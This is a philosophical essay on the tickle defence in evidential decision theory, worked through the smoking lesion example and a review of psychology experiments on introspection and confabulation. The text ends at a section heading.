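# Do people and AI systems know what causes their choices? The evidence and the tickle defence

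## What the tickle defence assumes about self-knowledge

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose when she does not know how things will turn out. Two of its main schools disagree about what makes an act worth choosing. Evidential decision theory is the view that she should choose the act that would give her the best news about outcomes. Causal decision theory is the view that she should choose the act expected to bring about the best outcomes, ignoring what the act merely indicates. Ahmed (2021) defends the first view in *Evidential Decision Theory* and sums it up as thinking about what decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

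Evidential and causal decision theory usually agree, since most acts that are good news are good news because of their effects. Studying before an exam, for example, is a good sign because it helps the student pass. The theories disagree when an act is a symptom of a condition it does nothing to cause. Evidential decision theory then seems to require a person to give up a harmless pleasure merely because people who enjoy it tend to have something wrong with them. Proponents of the tickle defence reply that whatever inclines a person to act shows up first in desires she can notice, and that once she has noticed them, the act gives her no further evidence about the condition.

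The tickle defence depends on a claim about how minds work. Psychologists have run many experiments that seem to test this claim, and researchers have recently begun to ask language models similar questions. Whether the results support or undermine the defence depends on what kind of self-knowledge it requires.

### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s the public learned that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies promoted the explanation that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and that smoking itself does no harm. The companies assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. The explanation was false, but philosophers kept it as a thought experiment, usually with a lesion in place of the gene.

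In the thought experiment, the lesion causes both an inclination to smoke and cancer. This common cause makes smoking and cancer correlated, although neither causes the other. In the standard version, as in the Alignment Forum's *Smoking Lesion*, smoking and cancer are not correlated among people who have the lesion, or among people who don't. The agent knows all this. She would rather smoke than not, and she would much rather not have cancer. The question is whether she should smoke.

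The two theories value an act A by the following formulas, the first evidential and the second causal:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

K is a possible state of the world that the act cannot influence, here having the lesion or not having it. The term u(A, K) is the value to the agent of doing A when K holds, and P is her degree of belief. To evaluate an act, one multiplies its value in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, set slightly fuller versions of the formulas side by side to show that the two theories differ in only one term. The evidential theorist uses the probability of the state given the act, P(K | A), while the causal theorist uses the plain probability of the state, P(K).

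To illustrate the disagreement, suppose 20% of people have the lesion. Of people with the lesion, 90% want to smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Of those who want to smoke, 90% do, and of those who don't want to, 10% smoke anyway, perhaps to be sociable. In a population of 1,000, this gives the following counts.

| Group | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
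|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 308 | 164 (53%) | 692 | 36 (5%) |
| People with the desire | 234 | 162 (69%) | 26 | 18 (69%) |
| People without the desire | 74 | 2 (3%) | 666 | 18 (3%) |

An agent who knows only the top row should assign the lesion a probability of about 0.53 if she smokes and about 0.05 if she abstains. Schwarz's chapter gives smoking a value of 1 without cancer and −9 with it, and abstaining a value of 0 without cancer and −10 with it. If we assume for simplicity that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, the evidential value of smoking is about −4.3 and that of abstaining is about −0.5, so an evidential decision theorist abstains. The causal formula uses the same probability of 0.2 for the lesion when evaluating either act. This gives smoking a value of −1 and abstaining a value of −2, so a causal decision theorist smokes.

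The evidential verdict, to abstain, looks bad here because abstaining deprives the agent of a pleasure without changing her chance of having the lesion. It only makes her estimate of her health more optimistic. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news, and the smoking lesion illustrates his complaint well.

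The smoking lesion is also a more awkward case for evidential decision theory than Newcomb's problem, which started the debate. In that problem, which Robert Nozick brought to philosophers' attention in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theorists normally take one box and causal decision theorists take both. Philosophers have never settled who is right, and an evidential decision theorist can simply accept the one-box answer. It is harder to accept abstaining from smoking in the lesion case, since almost everyone thinks that is the wrong advice, as Schwarz observes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on an earlier book by Ahmed.

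### How the desire screens off the act

The reply uses the lower rows of the table. If the agent notices before deciding that she has the desire to smoke, she belongs in the second row, where 69% of both smokers and abstainers have the lesion. Smoking then gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. The same is true if she notices that she lacks the desire, because in the third row the rate is about 3% for both groups.

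One fact screens off a second from a third when knowing the first makes the second uninformative about the third. The lesion leads to smoking only by producing the desire to smoke, so the desire screens off smoking from the lesion. Among people with the same desire, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't.

With the desire known, the evidential value of smoking is about −5.9 and that of abstaining is about −6.9. Both figures are much worse than before because the desire is itself bad news, and the agent now knows about it. But smoking is better by exactly 1, the same margin as in the causal formula, so both theories favour smoking.

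The correlation in the top row is still real. An insurer who knows that an applicant smokes, but knows nothing of her desires, is right to treat smoking as a warning sign. The agent's position differs only because she knows her own desires. If she didn't, she would be in the same position as the insurer, and evidential decision theory would imply that she should abstain.

### Eells's assumption

In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), the philosopher Ellery Eells tried to show that this result is general. He thought that taking both boxes was correct in Newcomb's problem, and that one could reach that answer without giving up the evidential rule. Much of the book argues that the rule, properly applied, leads to the same choices as causal decision theory.

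The argument rests on an assumption that Eells states on page 139 and that Huttegger (2023) quotes in full in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells supposes that a common cause leads a rational person to perform a symptomatic act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act rationally best. He also supposes that "our agent believes this hypothesis".

The addition matters because both formulas use the agent's own probabilities. If the lesion in fact worked through desire, but the agent thought it moved her hand directly, she would still treat smoking as evidence that she had the lesion. Psychological evidence matters too, because an agent who has read it has to fit her opinions to it. If causes often affect people's choices without working through their beliefs or desires, a well-informed agent cannot hold Eells's hypothesis, and the defence is available only to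 people who are mistaken about what causes their choices.

A common cause might also change how a person decides without changing what she wants, for instance by making her worse at weighing risks. Eells answers that the agent believes any such influence is negligible compared with her training, her genetic make-up and whatever else made her rational (p. 147, quoted in Khan (2023), *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*). This is another belief that an informed agent may be unable to keep.

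The word "tickle" comes from a fanciful version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger just when the million is in the box. In the discussion of the smoking lesion, a tickle is any state the agent can notice, usually a desire, through which a common cause inclines her to act. There may not be such a state in every case, so Eells relied on what philosophers call a metatickle, a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires. For example, a craving for a cigarette is a tickle, while "I value smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and I think it fairly unlikely that I have the lesion" is a metatickle. Someone with no craving still has beliefs and desires, so some proposition of this kind is always true of her, though she may not know it.

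Khan sets out the reasoning in a few lines. Let C be the common cause, A the act and T the proposition that describes the agent's beliefs and desires. If C affects A only by way of those beliefs and desires, then

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).

An agent who is certain of T gives it a probability of 1, so she can drop it:

P(A | C) = P(A | not C).

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions. If the cause makes no difference to the probability of the act, the act makes no difference to the probability of the cause:

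P(C | A) = P(C | not A).

Smoking is connected with cancer only through the lesion, so smoking is no longer evidence of cancer either. P(K | A) now equals P(K), so the two formulas give the same value to every act.

### The route, access and timing requirements

The tickle premise is the claim that the causes of a choice work through states the agent can know by introspection before choosing. Introspection here means learning about one's own mental states in a way that other people cannot use to learn about them. The premise has three parts, and each can fail while the others hold.

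The route requirement, that the common cause works only through beliefs and desires, justifies the first line of Khan's derivation. Suppose that the lesion both produces the desire and weakens people's resistance to it, so that 95% of those with the lesion and the desire smoke, compared with 60% of those with the desire alone. An agent who knows she has the desire must then put the probability that she has the lesion at about 0.78 if she smokes and 0.22 if she abstains. Even with perfect knowledge of her desire, her act is still evidence about the lesion, so abstaining is again the better news.

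The access requirement is that the agent knows the beliefs and desires in question. The step in which T drops out depends on it. Ahmed has suggested, following the philosopher Paul Horwich, that an agent cannot apply a decision rule without knowing figures such as the 1 that the smoker enters for smoking without cancer, which measures how much she wants to smoke. If so, a rational agent would meet the requirement automatically. Schwarz rejects this in his post. Decision theory requires an agent to choose what is in fact best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably with no idea of what they are, just as people speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. (The comparison is not Schwarz's.) I find this persuasive, so access has to be established by looking at real agents and cannot be inferred from their rationality.

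*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) reconstructs Eells's argument as requiring an agent who is fully aware, or aware enough, of her beliefs, desires and deliberation. This leaves open how much awareness is enough. We return later to what happens to the smoker's calculation when she has only a rough idea of her desire.

She must know all this before she acts, while both acts are still open to her. Huttegger points out that Eells's original argument has the agent certain of her beliefs and desires near the time of decision. Schwarz's post explains why discovering her desire by deciding to smoke would come too late, so she can't rely on that decision to screen off the act. If she has become certain that she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and the evidential value of abstaining is undefined, because the formula conditions on an act to which she gives zero probability.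 If she hasn't made up her mind and only thinks it fairly likely that she will smoke, learning that she will is still bad news.

Armendt's list of what Eells needs includes the first two of these requirements, followed by a condition on slips between choosing and acting, such as deciding to abstain and then smoking anyway. If the lesion made slips in one direction more likely than in the other, an act could be evidence of the lesion even when the choice behind it was not. Such a slip is best treated as another case in which the lesion affects the act other than through what the agent believes and wants.

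### Knowing a desire and knowing its cause

Of the 260 people in the example who have the desire to smoke, 180 have the lesion and 80 do not. The 80 acquired the desire in some other way, perhaps from their parents or from films. Each of the 260 can notice that she wants to smoke, but none can tell by introspection what caused the desire. This does not undermine the defence, which only requires her to know that she has the desire. Given that knowledge, she puts the probability that she has the lesion at 0.69, whether or not she smokes.

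An agent who knew what caused her desire would not need the tickle defence. If she could tell that her desire came from the lesion, she would already know that she had the lesion, so nothing she did could be further evidence about it.

Nor does she need to know which of her desires caused the act. Suppose she craves a cigarette and also wants to join her friends outside, and she lights up. She later says she smoked because of the craving, when really it was because she wanted company. She is wrong about why she smoked, but the figure of 0.69 depends only on her having the craving, and she was right about that. (The example assumes that the lesion doesn't affect how much people like company.) Eells seems to have had only this modest kind of knowledge in mind. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) quotes a passage in which Eells writes that a decision maker must monitor his deliberation.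 His example is that the decision maker "knows what his beliefs and desires are".

The agent does need one kind of causal knowledge, the general belief that causes such as the lesion work through desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports Horwich's related objection to Eells, that a person may know her beliefs and desires and still be unaware of the mechanism by which they produce her choice. If she doubts that she chooses by maximizing expected utility, she may learn something from her choice that she did not learn from her desires. This is a fair worry about the route requirement. But she could get a general belief about how lesions work from a medical textbook, and having that belief is quite different from being able to say what made her light a particular cigarette.

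Most psychology experiments on self-knowledge ask people what caused their choices. In the design that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made famous in the 1970s, an experimenter introduces an influence on people's choices and then asks them why they chose as they did. People who leave the influence out of their answer show that they don't know where a preference came from, or what decided their choice. But they may still have known, before choosing, which option they preferred. To test the access and timing requirements directly, an experimenter would have to ask people what they want before they act and compare their answers with an independent measure of what they want.

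Ignorance of causes can still matter to the defence indirectly. Sobel, making a different objection, describes a cinema-goer who believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn for sale. She thinks she will go out to the lobby only if the signal moves her to. If the signal works by giving her a stronger craving, she can notice the craving, and it does not matter that she never saw the word. If the signal gets her out of her seat without changing anything she can notice about her beliefs and desires, then the route requirement has failed, and her going to the lobby is evidence that there is popcorn for sale. Showing that people missed the signal does not distinguish these two possibilities. An experiment must also establish what the signal did to their desires and whether they could tell.

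## Experiments that plant a cause and then ask for reasons

The best-known evidence that people misjudge the causes of their choices comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed dozens of earlier experiments and added several small ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the 1977 paper as perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but add that no research programme was carrying on its work.

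Nisbett and Wilson thought people could go wrong at three points when they say what influenced them. They may not notice the stimulus. The psychologist W. R. Wilson, for example, played sequences of tones to people who were following a voice on another audio channel. They said they had heard no tones, and they couldn't tell the old sequences from new ones, but they liked the old ones better. People may also fail to notice their own response, such as a drop in fear. Or they may notice both the stimulus and the response but miss the link between them.

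People still answer readily when someone asks why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they rely on theories, mostly shared with the people around them, about what sort of thing causes what. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most disliked weren't there. Such answers will often be right. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him knows why, but anyone who saw it happen would know too.

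### The identical stockings

In the most famous of the experiments, passers-by in a shop took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. The 52 participants chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone said no. A companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a preference for the item on the right. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect by accident, while failing to influence people's choices by changing how the garments smelled.

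Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that people were almost certainly not basing their choice on position. They credit the argument to Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller, who made it in 1978. Most people inspected the stockings one pair at a time from left to right. A shopper who prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before will end up with the pair on the far right if all the pairs are identical. She is right to say that she is comparing quality, and position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees apartments on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday and takes the last. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. To show an unconscious influence, the interviewers would have had to ask shoppers whether they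 were comparing each pair with the one before, and they didn't.

Whether the tickle defence works here depends on how position affected the choice. Suppose a lesion causes cancer and also makes people inspect goods from left to right, so that choosing the right-hand pair is a sign of having it. On Newell and Shanks's account, the order of inspection leads the shopper to believe that the right-hand pair is best, and she picks it because she believes this. Once she knows what she believes, her pick gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Nisbett and Wilson tentatively suggested instead that people brought with them a shopper's habit of holding off on whatever they see early. If this habit moved her towards the right-hand pair without making it seem any better, the route requirement would fail and her pick would still be evidence of the lesion. The experiment can't separate these possibilities,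 because people bought nothing and the only choice the interviewers recorded was an opinion about quality.

The stockings were also identical, so any reason people gave for preferring one pair was going to be wrong. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, a philosopher calls this set-up a virtual invitation to confabulation, meaning a sincere but false or ungrounded explanation. The philosopher compares it to testing colour vision in poor light and concluding that people are terrible at seeing colours. Perhaps introspection works well when people have reasons, and they guess when they have none. This is a good objection to generalising from the stocking experiment, but it isn't evidence that introspection does better elsewhere. The philosopher admits that a fair test would be very difficult to design, because the experimenter would have to know the person's real reason.

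*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics about introspection have drawn the wrong lesson from the stockings experiment. It argues that they look for knowledge of the psychological causes of a decision process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself. It also argues that they mistake reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, for introspection. The first criticism seems right about the effect of the stockings' position. But the article defends people's ability to introspect how they decide, and the tickle defence does not require that ability.

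### Word pairs, a pill and a swinging cord

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues of this kind doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them.

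Many of the students may have been right about the box or their mothers. If 20 in every 100 students with a cue give the target answer, and 10 would have given it anyway, the cue made the difference for only about half of those who gave it. Nisbett and Wilson used the same subtraction to estimate how many students each cue had influenced. The number who reported an influence ranged from 0 to 244% of that estimate. For some words, far more students reported an influence than the cue had probably affected, which suggests they were guessing. But this doesn't show that a student who mentioned his mother was mistaken, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in their studies may often have been right to name some other cause as more important.

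Naming a detergent is also an unusual choice, because the students had nothing to gain from any particular answer. If the cue only made one brand come to mind first, it changed the answer without changing what anyone wanted. The route requirement would then not be met, though this would be a rather minor failure. By contrast, the smoker is choosing between two options she already has in mind.

In an experiment that Nisbett and Stanley Schachter published in 1966, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Everyone first swallowed a pill that had no effect. The experimenters told some of them that it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are also typical symptoms of electric shock. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Kozuch and Nichols, 2011) explains that the others were told to expect such things as numb feet, itching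 and a slight headache. The experimenters expected people in the first group to blame the pill for their symptoms and therefore put up with stronger shocks. The first group took four times as much current as the others.

An interviewer told each person in the first group that he had taken more shock than average and asked him why. One typical answer was that he used to build radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the interviewer explained the hypothesis, people typically found it interesting and thought it was probably true of many others, but not of themselves. Nisbett and Michael Storms got similar answers from insomniacs in 1970. People who took a dummy pill that would supposedly keep them alert reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, presumably because they blamed the pill, rather than their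 worries, for their restlessness. They explained the improvement by saying, for example, that an exam was over.

The evidence from these interviews is thin. Nisbett and Wilson took it from unpublished data, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *the limits of introspection* who checked the 1966 article found no mention of what participants thought about the pill's effect on them.

The questions may also have been a poor way to find out what people remembered. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report what they were paying attention to if someone asks for exactly that soon afterwards. The question "Why did you take more shock than average?" meets neither condition. It asks the person to explain a fact he didn't have while he was taking the shocks. He never compared himself with people in the other group, so he has no such comparison to remember. Ericsson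 and Simon also think that delay was a problem in most of the experiments, because people can lose what is in short-term memory within seconds once their attention shifts.

Ericsson and Simon have some evidence that better questions get better answers. Psychologists once reported that people in learning experiments changed their behaviour in response to rewards without realising it. Later experimenters asked people about their thoughts straight after the last trial, and generally found no learning without awareness of the rewards. But Ericsson and Simon don't deny that things people don't attend to can influence them. They explain the errors that Nisbett and Wilson collected by saying that people had to infer something they had never attended to, which a better interview can't recover.

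Nisbett and Wilson also relied on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution people found difficult was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked about the room and casually set a cord in motion. They typically started on the solution within 45 seconds. Most said something like it had just dawned on them. One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned the moving cord.

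Even these correct reports may not have come from memory. Maier had first given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped and denied that the real one had played any part. Ericsson and Simon point to another, less cited result of Maier's, which fits their view that people can report the stages of their thinking when there are stages to remember. Those who described the solution as arriving in a single step didn't remember the hint, while everyone who described more than one step did.

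Whichever interpretation is correct, everyone who picked up a weight knew that a swinging cord would solve the problem. The hint had given them this belief, and they acted on it. They were wrong only about where the belief came from, and the tickle defence allows for this.

### Comparing participants with observers

If people explain their behaviour with theories that everyone shares, someone who wasn't there should be able to explain it equally well. An observer comparison tests this by asking people who did not make a choice to explain it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran one in which women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file mentioned each of four facts: that she was attractive, that she had superb academic credentials, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been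 in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each of the five factors had affected each rating.

The observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. The correlations below compare the readers' average reports with the observers' predictions and with the actual effects of the five factors. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

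| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good academic credentials make a person seem clever. The observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgements, the readers' accuracy was close to zero or worse, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same theories. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

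People also named influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a passage about the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moved the students said they were. Yet 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the emotional impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same. Nisbett and Wilson say openly that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that they were no better than the participants at guessing which influences would work.

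Smith and Miller replied to the 1977 paper a year later in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. They argued that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data, they found what they considered clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes.

The original correlations are based on group averages, so they don't rule out self-knowledge in individual readers. Suppose that half the readers like the applicant more for spilling her coffee, half like her less by the same amount, and each of them knows which. The average effect and the average report are then both zero. Observers who know nothing about the individual readers will probably guess zero too, which matches the readers' average report even though every reader knows something about herself that no observer does. The experimenters couldn't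 have detected such differences by comparing averages, because each woman read only one version of the file.

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had made their position unfalsifiable. In the 1977 paper, if people and observers both explain the people's behaviour correctly, Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to a shared theory that happens to be right. If people explain their own behaviour better than observers do, Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to other kinds of private knowledge, such as a person's history or what he was paying attention to. Neither result counts as access to a mental process, and it is hard to think of a report that would.

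In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argue that the results could also reflect demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that suggest how people should respond. They also argue that similarity between observers and participants is a confounded test. The two groups could give the same answer for different reasons. By the time Newell and Shanks wrote their review, other researchers had run comparisons in which participants did better than observers. The claim that people explain their own behaviour no better than outsiders can is therefore too strong.

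In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson himself limited the original argument, that people have no special access to the causes of their responses, to responses that come from unconscious processes. He accepted that people do have special access to the causes of responses that their conscious thinking produces. This leaves open how many ordinary choices belong in each group.

### Knowing what one feels

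In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson already distinguished the contents of a mind from the processes that produce them. The contents include sensations, emotions, evaluations, plans and the focus of attention. Nisbett and Wilson say that people have "direct access to a great storehouse of private knowledge" about these, and that almost all psychologists and philosophers would credit people with knowing more than observers about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. People may lack access to the processes by which one thing in the mind leads to another, but Nisbett and Wilson never claimed that people are ignorant of their own minds in general.

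Kozuch and Nichols make much the same distinction between states and processes. Intending to go bowling is a state, while deciding to get a sandwich because one is hungry is a process. They think Nisbett and Wilson probably hold a mixed view, that people introspect the states involved in a decision and then infer which of them caused it. If this mixed view is correct, the smoker can introspect her desire for a cigarette, which is enough for the access requirement. Kozuch and Nichols attribute a more radical view to the philosopher Peter Carruthers, that people have to infer their states as well. That view would be a greater threat to the tickle defence, especially if people could infer their states only after they had acted.

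One of the 1977 experiments clearly shows the difference between contents and processes. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful of his students. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His warmth or coldness had affected how they judged these traits. Students who saw the cold version knew that they disliked him, but they had the cause backwards, insisting that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

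People can also be aware of an opinion without realising that it is new. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high school students gave their views on busing, the policy of transporting pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed with each other discussed it with a fourth, whom the experimenters had given persuasive arguments for the other side. Many changed their minds. When asked to recall their original views, they remembered something much closer to their new ones, although they knew that the experimenters could check. People like this would be unreliable about what they used to think, but the tickle defence requires them to know only what they think now, and the experimenters relied on the students' own statements for that.

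Wilson continued to believe that people can know what they like without knowing why. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) think there is probably a good deal of truth in the saying "I may not know why, but I know what I like." This belief helps the defence, but it is mostly an assumption. Nisbett and Wilson appealed to what almost all psychologists and philosophers would say, and did not test whether people know their own emotions and evaluations. Some of the evidence in the first part of Nisbett and Wilson's paper suggests that people sometimes don't know them.

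### When behaviour changed and reported feelings did not

In a 1967 experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides of snakes and slides of the word "SHOCK", which was followed by an electric shock. Meanwhile they listened to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The experimenters made the sound speed up for the word but not for the snakes, hoping that people would conclude they weren't so afraid of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but knew they meant nothing. Yet when asked, they did not report being less afraid of snakes.

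Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues found something similar in 1969. They asked people to repeat a learning task that involved painful shocks, and gave some a good reason to do so and others a poor one. Those with the poor reason learned faster the second time and showed a weaker skin response to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. But they didn't report significantly less pain.

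Nisbett and Wilson looked for every study of this sort that measured both behaviour and reported feelings. In most of them, the groups behaved differently but did not differ significantly in what they said they felt. In most of the rest, the difference in behaviour was more reliable than the difference in reported feelings. Two studies found no correlation between reported motives and behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the other investigators to ask for their correlations. Only three still had the data and could supply the figures, and all three correlations were close to zero.

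This part of the paper is less famous than the stocking study but much more relevant to the tickle defence. If the investigators were right about what had happened, the people in these studies failed to report the change in feeling that altered their behaviour, as well as failing to explain it. A common cause that worked in the same way would make a person more willing to act without giving her a noticeable tickle.

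But the results do not establish this. The false heartbeat may have reduced people's fear without their noticing, in which case the access requirement fails. Or their fear may have stayed the same, and they approached the snake because they now believed they could cope with it. They might have reported that belief if asked. The sounds may also have made them bolder without changing any belief or desire, which would violate the route requirement. Another possibility is that fear did change but the ratings missed it, since rating one's own fear is a rough measure, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was none. In Zimbardo's experiment, the measures of behaviour were learning speed and skin response, which are not choices.

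Smith and Miller suspected that Nisbett and Wilson were partly defending a theory. Attribution theory, which inspired the snake, pill and insomnia experiments, explains people's reactions by the causes they assign to their own feelings. The predicted effects appeared in behaviour but not in what people said, which was embarrassing for the theory. If people have no access to such processes, the missing reports are no longer a problem. But someone with less faith in the theory could conclude that the supposed changes never took place. Nisbett and Wilson argued that, whatever the process was, the experimenters had changed something that made a difference, and people didn't mention it. This shows that people miss causes, but not that they are unaware of their own feelings.

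The pill experiment is more encouraging in this respect. Nisbett and Wilson list it among the studies in which reported feelings differed between groups, though less reliably than behaviour did. So people who didn't realise that the pill had affected them could apparently still report something of how the shocks felt, and the tickle defence is about the feeling.

### Which requirement each experiment tests

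The table sorts the experiments by the part of the tickle premise on which they bear.

| Experiment | What people failed to report | Requirement it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Identical stockings | The effect of position | Route, if position worked without changing their opinion of the stockings |
| Word pairs | The effect of the cue | Route, though only for which answer came to mind |
| Pill and shocks | The role of the pill | Access, which people partly met, since their reported feelings differed |
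| Two cords | The hint, in most cases | None, since they knew the belief they acted on |
| Job applicant | How much each factor counted | None, since the questions were about causes |
| Teacher's manner | Which judgement caused which | None, since they knew that they disliked him |
| Boa constrictor | Any reduction in fear | Access or route, depending on what changed |
| Repeated shocks | Any significant reduction in pain | Access, though the behaviour was not a choice |

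None of these experiments tests the timing requirement, because the experimenters questioned people after they had responded. Ericsson and Simon describe experiments that come closer. In Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell's 1963 card-sorting study, people stated the rule they were following on each trial and then placed a card. They put it where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that people can report what they are about to do and then do it. But sorting cards is simple and involves no strong desires, and stating a rule may make a person more likely to follow it.

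Asking people about their preferences before they act can also change those preferences. Wilson and colleagues suggest that when people analyse their reasons, they focus on features that sound like plausible causes of their opinion, such as the colours of a painting, and may overlook others that had mattered more. Their preference then shifts to fit the new reasons. A smoker who asks herself why she wants a cigarette may decide that it is mainly for the company and that she doesn't much want to smoke. If the old craving returns when someone offers her a cigarette, she will act on a different desire from the one she identified. She may avoid this by asking herself only how much she wants a cigarette.

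## Reasons people give for choices they did not make

When shoppers explained why they preferred one of four identical pairs of stockings, Nisbett and Wilson knew that position had affected the group's choices, but they didn't know what any one shopper had been thinking. Other researchers have found ways to show that an individual's explanation is false. Some tested patients in whom the part of the brain that controls speech lacked the relevant information. Others asked people to explain choices they had not made.

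### Split-brain patients

The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through a thick band of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum. Surgeons have cut this band in a small number of people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading from one side to the other. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and largely controls the opposite hand. If a picture flashes up to the left of where one of these split-brain patients is looking, only the right hemisphere receives it, and the information can't cross to the left hemisphere.

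In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this in a test of a teenage patient known as P.S. He looked at a point in the middle of a screen. A picture of a chicken's claw flashed on the right, so it reached his left hemisphere, and a snow scene flashed on the left, so it reached his right hemisphere. He was then asked to pick cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, and both were sensible matches. When asked why he chose them, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

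This explanation came from the left hemisphere, which had no information about the snow. P.S. could see his hand pointing at a shovel, and he came up with a reason that connected the shovel with the claw. He didn't say he was guessing. Gazzaniga later proposed that something similar happens in everyone, and that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that builds plausible stories about why we act as we do.

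The case of P.S. is weak evidence for such a general claim. Few people have had the operation, researchers have studied only a handful of them closely, and years of epilepsy may have changed how their brains are organised. The test does show that someone can explain his own act fluently and wrongly with no apparent doubt. It can't show how often people with intact brains do this, because their hemispheres share information, so most of them would have mentioned seeing the snow.

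The test is also an odd case for the tickle defence. Suppose a disease made P.S.'s right hemisphere favour shovels. As far as he could tell us, he would learn of this inclination only by watching his left hand point. But his right hemisphere evidently had the information already and acted on it. Eells had in mind an agent who can use what she knows when she decides, whereas surgery had separated the knowledge behind P.S.'s act from his ability to talk about it.

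### The swapped photographs

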